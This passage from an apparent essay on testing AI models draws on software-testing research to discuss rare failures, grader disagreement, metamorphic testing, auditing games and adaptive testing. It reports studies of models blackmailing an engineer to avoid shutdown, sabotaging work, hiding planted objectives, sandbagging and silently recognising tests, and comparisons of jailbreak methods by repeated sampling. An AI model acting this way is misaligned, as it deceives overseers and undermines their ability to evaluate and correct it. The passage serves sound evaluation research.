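Rarer failures are easier to mistake for fixed ones. If a prompt fails 2 per cent of the time and the developers make a change that does nothing, a set of 20 runs will still show no failures about two times in three. "Fixed" therefore has to mean that the failure rate is below a chosen limit, with enough fresh runs to support the claim. A limit of 1 per cent requires about 300 runs without a failure.

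### How consistent current models are

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and ran each prompt six times on 18 models. From those runs they calculated the chance that a model would answer correctly in all of four runs of one prompt, and in all 16 runs of a family. Three of the models show the range:

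| Model | One run correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct | All 16 in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The gap between the second and third columns of figures comes from prompts that a model answers correctly only some of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra the gap is 0.4 percentage points, so when it gets a prompt wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong again. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the gap is 31 points. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall in the last column came from prompts that failed in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts that failed in only some.

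A model's settings can greatly affect how consistent its results are across runs. When Kelly and colleagues set GPT-6.2 Astra to low reasoning effort, its score on single runs fell by only 2.9 points, but its score for all 16 runs fell to 74.3 per cent, and the gap between the two scores grew from 0.4 to 7.2 points. A session record should therefore include both reasoning effort and temperature.

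A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would still be unpredictable, because users word the same request in different ways. Among the 12 best models, failing one of the four prompts in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. In most families where one of these models failed at all, it failed on just one prompt.

These prompts are harder for models than ordinary questions because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They are also short and have definite answers, whereas a long conversation with a distressed user leaves far more room for variation. Still, the results suggest that the best way to divide runs between new prompts and repeats depends on the model. An evaluator would learn more from new prompts than from repeats with GPT-6.2 Astra at full effort, but she has more reason to repeat prompts with Flash-Lite.

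### Comparing attack success rates

Repeated runs can also make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two ways of getting a Llama 2 model to comply with harmful requests. The study's new method had a success rate of 89 per cent and the older one 31 per cent. But the new method produced 392 answers to each request, of which only the most promising was judged, while the older one produced a single answer. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

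Repeating a plain request may work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from another study and sent each one 50 times, at a very high temperature, to a small Llama 2 model. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had reached 88 per cent with about 50 tries, although with a different judge. The model is old, but an evaluator who reports the best of 50 tries should still compare it with 50 tries of the unaltered request.

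Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, there was only one where complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on requests like these is weak evidence about a model's safety.

Errors by the judge can also create an apparent difference between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each comply with half of all harmful requests, and a judge that correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers. The measured rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 per cent, because the judge tends to miss harmful answers from one system and to flag harmless ones from the other. They recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

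When failures are rare, the judge's errors can outnumber them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful. A judge that catches all ten but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless answers will flag about 110 in total, and somebody then has to read all 110 to find the ten.

### Failures too rare to sample

If a model gives millions of answers a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers will reach people every day. An evaluator would need to run the same prompt about 300,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which are too low to estimate by ordinary sampling. One approach it describes is to break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an answer has to pass six stages before it fails, and a tenth of the answers that reach each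 stage pass it, an evaluator can estimate the six probabilities and multiply them to get one in a million.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a related method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. It starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to check for signs inside the model that an unfinished answer is heading towards the failure. It then continues more copies of the answers that show these signs and fewer of the others, and gives each copy a smaller weight so that the estimated failure rate isn't inflated. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling.

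The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which outside testers of a commercial model don't usually have. It also can't estimate the rate of a failure until someone has thought of that failure and defined it.

### Intermittent failures in ordinary software

Programmers have long struggled with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail even though the code hasn't changed. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the tests of a quantum computing library 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. They used the same formula to calculate how many runs it takes to catch a flaky test. The median flaky test failed 9 times in 10,000, far less often than a prompt that fails 2 per cent of the time.

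The objection is mathematically correct, but research on flaky tests offers useful warnings for people who test models. For *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*, Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) ran 637 flaky tests at Microsoft 500 times each, and only 119 both passed and failed. They also found that developers believed they had fixed some tests by making them wait longer, when the failure rate had not changed. In the quantum library, one release had no flaky tests in 10,000 runs, but the release before it had 21 and the one after it had 18.

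Runs may also not be independent. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75 per cent belonged to groups that tended to fail in the same runs, mostly because of network trouble or unstable outside services. A chatbot could likewise fail repeatedly while its search tool is down for ten minutes. If an evaluator sends all 300 prompts during those ten minutes, or just after them, her upper bound of 1 per cent will be wrong. Spreading the runs over several days would help.

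Flaky tests are exceptions in ordinary software, whereas a chat model's answers normally involve random draws. Kim and colleagues found 62 flaky tests among 27,026. The unreliable part is also usually the test rather than the program. At Microsoft, 71 per cent of the repairs to flaky tests changed only the test code, and about 12 per cent changed the program itself. But when a model gives a wrong answer one time in 50, the product itself is unreliable.

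The usual remedy for a flaky test is to run it again. Microsoft's system reran each failed test once by default and let the work continue if the second run passed. This has drawbacks even for ordinary software. A practitioner interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) warned that reruns can hide actual problems, and wanted a new test to pass a thousand times before anyone relied on it. According to the Google Testing Blog, about 84 per cent of the changes from pass to fail at Google involved a flaky test, and people often ignored real failures as a result.

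The rule would be much worse for a model. A prompt that gives users a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time would fail twice in a row only 4 per cent of the time, so it would pass the test in 96 per cent of cases.

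## Where models differ from programs: specification, coverage and repair

Rerunning a prompt shows how often a model fails, provided somebody can tell which answers are failures. In the jEdit experiments, testers could check results against a user's guide. They also had a list of functions to test. A programmer can often correct a fault in an editor by changing one place in the code, and jEdit behaved the same way whether a student was testing it or a programmer was writing code with it. None of these conditions is guaranteed with a generative model, though some of the difficulties are less serious than they seem.

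### When people disagree about what counts as a failure

A tester can check whether the payroll assistant gives this year's tax rate, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply to a grieving user is too cold or whether an answer excuses censorship.

For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students scored 100 answers on a scale from 1, for strongly rejecting a limit on a right, to 5, for strongly endorsing it. They gave the same score to 56 answers and were within one point of each other on 95. If an evaluator counts scores of 4 and 5 as failures, the one-point difference between a 3 and a 4 determines whether an answer passes.

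Two people would sometimes agree even if they guessed, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If raters agree on a share *p* of the items and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The students' kappa was 0.43.

People agree more when the question is more specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI models, pairs of people judged whether each of 90 answers broke a particular rule. They agreed on 88.9 per cent of the answers, compared with the roughly 54 per cent expected by chance, a figure implied by the published kappa of 0.76. This is good agreement, but the pairs still disagreed on ten answers, so a tester's count of failures depends partly on who confirms them. That was much less of a problem with crashes in jEdit.

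Conversations are harder to judge without a specific rule. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

Using a model as the grader doesn't remove the disagreement. *EUDAIMONIA*'s grader agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.71). *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, reports 0.52 between grader and human and 0.54 between two humans. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. An evaluator may therefore lose little by replacing a person with a model, but when two people disagree about an answer, the grader's agreement with one doesn't show that the other is wrong.

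Model graders can also do badly where people agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97, so human variation couldn't explain why two model graders differed from them. Model graders don't always agree with each other either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models that labelled answers as safe or unsafe, and each pair disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the answers.

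Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking narrower questions. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which used a yes-or-no question about safety, kappa between the grader and people was 0.81 to 0.84 in three Indian languages. But some uncertainty comes from the subject matter. In *IndicSafe* (2026), kappa between the grader and people was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts, where evaluators most need help.

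### Checking answers against each other

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer can still use a partial oracle. Itkonen and colleagues describe consistency heuristics, rules of thumb by which a tester compares a program's behaviour with its own history, with similar products and with what users would expect. An evaluator can make all three comparisons with a model, for example by giving the same question to its previous version or to a competitor's model. If the answers differ, she should investigate, though she doesn't yet know which is wrong. Even if they agree, they may be wrong, because both models may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

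Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, makes such comparisons systematic. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates this with squaring. You may not know the square of 3,871, but you know that −3,871 must have the same one. The general form of such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, is

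R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where *f* is the program. If the two inputs are related in the first way, the two outputs must be related in the second. A test fails when the inputs are related as they should be and the outputs aren't.

Suppose a company uses a model to rate employees' complaints from 1 (minor) to 5 (urgent). One complaint reads: "Anna says that her manager mocked her accent in two meetings." The model rates it 3. One personnel officer agrees and another thinks it should be 4, so they have no expected result. But they do agree on how the rating should respond to three changes:

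| Change to the complaint | What the rating should do | Rating before | Rating after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "Anna" with "Maria" | Stay the same | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| Say the same thing in other words | Stay the same | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| Add "She is now afraid to come to work" | Stay the same or rise | 3 | 2 | Fail |

In the last row, at least one of the two ratings must be wrong, and the officers can report the failure without settling their argument. Before reporting it, they should run both versions several times, since the rating may have fallen by chance. The tests also can't detect every fault, since a model that rated every complaint 1 would pass all three.

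In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and used 36 of them in about 560,000 tests of three models. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a description of a man implied that he was performing. It correctly answered that the description didn't settle whether he was, but when the researchers paraphrased the input, it answered that he was performing.

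The models broke the relations in 18 per cent of tests on average. The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged about 62 per cent to be real failures. Most of the false alarms came from faulty changes to the input. For example, an automatic misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, so a different answer could not reasonably count as a failure.

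The tests also missed most wrong answers. In question answering, the model's original answer was wrong in 24 per cent of tests, but the relation still held in seven out of eight of these (21 per cent of all tests), probably because the model made the same mistake both times. These models are old, and current models' errors may be easier to detect this way, because when the best models failed in one of Kelly and colleagues' families of four related prompts, they usually failed on only one.

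Metamorphic testing can help with both scripted and exploratory testing. Once someone has written a relation, a program can apply it to thousands of inputs, so a scripted test doesn't need an expected result for each one. An explorer can use relations by hand and may discover new ones. For example, if the officer sees a rating fall after a complaint gets worse, the officer can write a rule against this and check it on every other complaint.

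### A list of functions and a set of prompts

A tester who has a list of an editor's functions can see which ones nobody has tested. Ticking off every function doesn't guarantee good testing, but the list gives the tester a total to measure against. A set of prompts has no such total:

| | Text editor | Payroll assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator starts with | 40 functions from the manual | 300 prompts she has written |
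| Halfway through | She can name the 20 functions still to test | She can name the 150 prompts still to send, but not the questions missing from her set |
| When something new appears | The programmers add a function | An employee thinks of a new question |
| If everything passes | Every function works in at least one case | The assistant gave acceptable answers to 300 prompts |

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but even ten sensible choices for each token would leave 10²⁰ prompts.

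The adding program also had too many inputs to test them all, but testers could pick a few, because a program that adds 17 and 25 correctly will probably add 18 and 25 correctly. The main difficulty with models is that evaluators have much less reason to assume that similar prompts will be treated alike. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, including a test with an invented scenario in which an AI had a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A test designer could easily have assumed that the name didn't matter and tried only one.

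Researchers have proposed ways to measure coverage of a model's behaviour, but Magalhaes and colleagues write that the techniques for testing such systems are often limited in scale or applicability. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Kutasov and colleagues' tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, but they write that they can't rule out harmful actions in scenarios the tests don't include.

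Random sampling partly gets around this because it doesn't need a list of every possible question. If the company picks 300 of its employees' past conversations at random and experts find no failures in them, it can put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate in conversations like these. The bound doesn't apply to next year's questions, or to someone trying to make the assistant reveal a colleague's salary.

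Charters can still divide up the work. In the student projects that Magalhaes and colleagues studied, charters and goals often focused on different wordings, unusual inputs and the boundaries of a model's behaviour. A manager could also divide the work by subject, language and the kind of employee using the assistant. Six subjects, two languages and four kinds of employee make 48 combinations. At one session per combination and two sessions per tester per day, two testers would need 12 working days. Afterwards the session sheets show which combinations nobody has examined, but they can't show that she should have varied something else as well, such as the assistant's name.

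Any such plan should distinguish a model that only chats from one that can use tools, such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved in their scenarios largely because nearly all of its training in harmless behaviour had consisted of chats without tools. That training had been enough when people mostly used the models for chatting. Good behaviour in fifty chat sessions is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave once it can send email.

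### What a repair changes

One failed test can lead to a very general repair. To fix the length fault, the programmer changes the editor to compare the texts themselves. The editor then saves "bats", which a tester tried, and every other edit that leaves the length unchanged, even those nobody tried, because they all depended on the same line of code.

Terragni contrasts this with a model, where the cause of a failure may lie in billions of parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. A developer can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt, which is quick but may leave the underlying tendency in place. Otherwise the developer has to train the model further, and it is uncertain how far the effects will extend beyond the training examples.

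Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a serious failure. In fictional scenarios, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, each giving the AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take it. The rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with a larger set of these transcripts, it fell to about 1 per cent.

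The repair appeared to work when judged by the tests, but training of this kind didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model much better in general.

A different set of examples did better, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma rather than facing one itself. This set was 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like scenarios, but it reduced misbehaviour on the tests by as much and also improved the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing it the behaviour, but they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

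Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similar results for a related method, which trains a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behaviour made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues got lasting improvements from documents about good behaviour, so the two companies' results conflict, perhaps because they used different models and documents.

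The result of a repair can also depend on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same training in good behaviour, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A developer therefore can't assume that a repair that worked on one model will work on the next.

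Chen, Wen and Kirchner report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten kinds, the leading methods also improved scores on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing also reduced almost all of the failures in open-ended audits. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

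These findings are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues. A repair can generalise within one kind of failure, at least in small models, if developers check it against several different tests of that failure, but it may not affect other kinds of misbehaviour.

A fixed set of prompts becomes weaker evidence once developers have used it to guide a repair. Suppose a model fails on 22 of 100 prompts. The developers train it on similar prompts, and it then fails on only one of the original 100. The failure rate may have fallen to about 1 per cent everywhere, or it may still be 22 per cent on every other kind of prompt. The set gives the same result in both cases, so the developers can tell which happened only by testing the model on prompts that played no part in the repair. Once they use those prompts to guide the next repair, they need new ones.

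Training a model on prompts like those in its test creates a worse problem than the pesticide paradox. An old script for the editor that passes still shows that saving works in that case and probably in similar ones, but a model trained on such prompts may pass without having improved much elsewhere. To find out whether a repair works on other prompts, developers need exploratory testers who haven't seen the training examples, or a set of prompts withheld from the developers themselves.

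### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary programs can behave differently under test if somebody designs them to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A language model may start to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text includes descriptions of tests and many test scenarios look artificial.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. This was partly because the model had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This only partly suppressed the recognition, so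 the rate might have been higher if the model had not recognised the tests at all.

Kutasov and colleagues give another reason for Sonnet 4.5's good results. Anthropic had trained it and one other released model on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever used blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two explanations may be connected, because training on thousands of test-like scenarios gives a model many chances to learn what they look like.

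Evaluators can't rely on a model's answers to reveal that it has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but hadn't said so. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

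An artificial scenario can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude sometimes treated their scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI usually go. If so, some of the blackmail happened because Claude was continuing a story, and it might be less common in a real office. An evaluator who learns that a model recognised the test therefore knows the result is unreliable, but may not know whether it makes the model look better or worse than it is.

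Published test prompts can also end up in the text used to train later models. A model may then have seen the right answers, or may simply recognise the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Most outside evaluators can't choose their models that way, but they can keep some of their prompts private or write new ones.

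Exploratory testers write new prompts in every session, so a model should be less likely to have seen their prompts before. It is less clear that they are harder to recognise as testers. A payroll clerk who tests a model with her usual work questions may look just like any other employee, but a red teamer who makes ten increasingly strange requests in a row probably stands out.

### Security testing as the better comparison

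Someone could object that security testing is a better comparison than jEdit, because security testers already assume that they face an opponent. They don't expect to list every possible attack, they don't treat a failed attack as proof of safety, and they expect attackers to look for a way around each repair. A company that tests its defences may even keep the date from its staff so that they behave as usual.

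For much of red teaming, this is the better comparison. If the charter is to make the payroll assistant reveal a colleague's salary, the tester has a clear definition of failure, and one success is enough to report. Nobody needs to know what share of possible prompts she tried. After the repair, she should repeat the prompt that worked and also try new attacks.

Most people who use a model aren't attacking it. An employee might ask about her tax and get last year's rate, a failure that a security tester might never look for. To learn how often this happens, the company needs to ask ordinary questions many times and have a payroll expert check the answers, which is closer to testing a program than to breaking into one. Comparing model testing to security testing also helps little when people disagree about whether an answer was wrong.

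The comparison is also incomplete because a model may detect that it is being tested. In security testing, the opponent is usually a person outside the system, and the system can't tell a tester from a real attacker. Keeping the date of a test from staff doesn't help if the prompt reveals the test to the model. Evaluators therefore need scenarios that resemble real use and, where they have access, checks of the model's internal activity. Outside testers of a commercial chatbot can use only the realistic scenarios.

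## Experiments on AI models: planted flaws and borrowed testing methods

The jEdit researchers had seeded some of the defects themselves, so they knew part of what testers missed. Researchers can similarly train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then ask people who don't know the flaw to look for it. Others have borrowed methods from software testing and counted what people using those methods found in a model. Both kinds of study are closer in design to the jEdit experiments than ordinary red teaming is.

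### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Open-ended investigation can therefore find a flaw that the investigators have no description of. But with only four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. No team had to work from prompts written in advance, so the game can't show whether exploring did better than a script would have. The game is also hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't play again.

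AI agents can play as often as the researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three of them:

| Agent | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model | 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled many runs |
| Evaluation agent | Build a fixed set of tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named | 88% of runs produced tests that told models with the behaviour from models without it |
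| Broad red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and look for anything worrying | 7 of 10 planted behaviours, with a person reviewing the transcripts |

These figures fit the Swedish focus groups' practice of exploring first and writing tests afterwards. They don't show that fixed tests work better than exploring, because the evaluation agent already had information about what to look for.

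The investigator often fixated on an early hypothesis, which is a risk for any explorer who bases each test on the last result. Pooling runs helped, though perhaps less than one would expect. If the runs failed independently, there would be a 43 per cent chance of at least one success in four, and the researchers pooled "many". Either the runs missed the same things, or the agent that combined them didn't always recognise the right answer. A team can't assume that running the same agent repeatedly is as useful as having different testers.

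### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of differing strength.

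Their investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which made the model continue many pieces of raw text instead of answering as an assistant, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

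In one condition, the investigator could also read transcripts from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, converses with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. A person starts each conversation with a short instruction about what to examine, much like a charter, and the auditor decides what to type next. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 of these instructions on each model and gave the investigator the 50 most worrying transcripts.

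This lowered its success rate to 30.9 per cent. The instructions mostly concerned dramatic opportunities for sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours involved sabotage. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used their questions on ideas taken from Petri. The transcripts still helped with some behaviours. Investigators with Petri correctly identified the models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. For models that withheld information to protect animals, the number of correct identifications fell from 60 without Petri to 37 with it.

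This result weakens Jonathan Bach's case for giving an explorer the notes from earlier sessions. If the earlier charters were too narrow, an explorer who reads the notes may search too narrowly as well. Letting some testers begin without the notes could help. Because the result comes from a small model and the first version of Petri, it is a reason to be cautious about sharing notes, but not enough to support a rule against it.

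Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The tool has changed since Sheshadri and colleagues used it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and better ways to keep a model from noticing it is being tested. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that researchers can now adjust the auditor and the model under test separately.

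Like the human testers in earlier experiments, the investigator sometimes saw a failure without recognising it. Some models became more and more excitable during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even though Petri's summaries described it directly. Other behaviours hardly ever appeared. For example, one set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees, and the investigator seldom found this by chatting. This is the coverage problem again, because no list of functions would have included posing as an Anthropic employee.

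### When some of the models are innocent

An investigator with ten guesses can make nine wrong ones without penalty. In practice, a developer could spend days on each wrong guess. Two other games counted false alarms by including models with no planted flaws.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a small team that tried to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. After 160 person-hours, the team judged only one model correctly. After another 80 hours with more methods, it judged two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.

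An auditor at Anthropic did far better in two hours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. The auditor then judged all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss.

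The automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the evidence was in individual transcripts but didn't show up in the averages or the summary, because even the harmless models misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways. Reading every transcript in two hours would have allowed less than four seconds for each, so the auditor read only some of the highest-scoring ones and found clear sabotage in them.

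This is good evidence for keeping full transcripts in the session record and having a person read some of them. It is weaker evidence for the value of domain experts. The auditor does this job for Anthropic's real releases, but nobody gave the same transcripts to a beginner for comparison.

The two games had such different results largely because of what the researchers planted. Taylor and colleagues' opponents tried to fool the team and gave the innocent models odd habits to attract suspicion. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs were not trained to avoid auditors. The success rate in a game like this therefore depends on the flaw and the decoys as much as on the testers.

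### CheckList: a list of things to try

Long before these games, researchers had begun to borrow directly from software testing. At the time, they usually tested a language model by measuring its accuracy on examples set aside from its training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called CheckList instead. It gives the tester a list of abilities that most language tasks need, such as handling negation, typing errors and the order of events. For each ability, the tester writes simple cases with known answers, or metamorphic tests. Templates can turn one idea into hundreds of cases.

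Three commercial models that labelled text as positive or negative failed at least 90 per cent of the time on very easy sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The team behind Microsoft's model had already tested it extensively, and customers had been using it for some time, but the team still found many new bugs in about five hours with CheckList.

The paper also includes an experiment. Eighteen people with some training in language processing had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing:

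| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but helped each person find less than one more bug on average, a difference too small to mean much with six people in each group.

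Despite CheckList's name, all the testers in this experiment were closer to exploring than to following a script, because they chose their own tests and could look at the results before writing more. On Ghazi and colleagues' five levels, the experiment roughly compares freestyle testing with testing under a charter that suggests where to look. The testers with the charter did much better. This supports using charters to divide up work on a model, and it fits the complaints of the jEdit students who didn't know what to test next. The experiment doesn't show how much effort scripted testing takes, because no group had to write all its tests beforehand.

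The testers rated the severity of the bugs they found, and a bug counted if it scored at least three out of five. They may have been generous, though a new person who rated the same bugs reached nearly identical totals. The experiment had no planted flaws, so nobody knows what share of the model's weaknesses any group found.

### AdaTest: a model suggests the next test

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) kept a person involved but had a language model write many of the tests. Their tool, AdaTest, starts with a few tests on one topic. GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones, AdaTest runs them on the model under test, and the user sees those that failed or came closest to failing. The user keeps the valid ones, and GPT-3 uses these as examples in the next round.

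Each round can bring the tests closer to a failure. One user started with "This is not good", which the model under test correctly labelled as negative. Variations about pizza and Thai snails lowered its confidence in that label. The model later labelled "I didn't think the eggs were very good" as positive, with 94 per cent confidence.

Ten experts tested two models with both AdaTest and CheckList, in eight tasks of eight minutes each. Not counting the invalid tests and near-duplicates that the researchers removed, the experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. CheckList's ready-made tests had rarely exposed failures on some of the same topics. For example, Microsoft's model correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive, but an AdaTest user found that it labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

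The result supports the idea that quick feedback helps testers find failures in models, but doesn't prove it, because AdaTest changed two things at once. GPT-3 wrote the tests, which saved time, and it based them on earlier results. The jEdit experiments had the same problem. Researchers could separate the two effects by having GPT-3 write all its tests at the start and letting the user run them in a fixed order.

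In a second experiment, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political comments that a content filter wrongly flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as by typing their own comments. Everyone typed their own comments before using AdaTest, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would leave at least a fourfold improvement.

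The participants wrote comments for both their own political side and the other. Independent raters from the side each comment was meant to represent said whether they could see themselves posting it. They said yes about twice as often when the writer belonged to that side. This is some of the best evidence here for using testers with different backgrounds. A conservative pretending to be a progressive could produce plenty of "failures", but progressives wouldn't post many of those comments themselves.

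AdaTest also showed that retraining a model on the failures from one round often caused it to fail elsewhere. For example, a model retrained to stop labeling neutral statements about immigration as negative began labeling strongly negative ones as neutral. Another round of adaptive testing found the new failures, which a fixed set of old tests could easily have missed.

### The 2023 study and what came after

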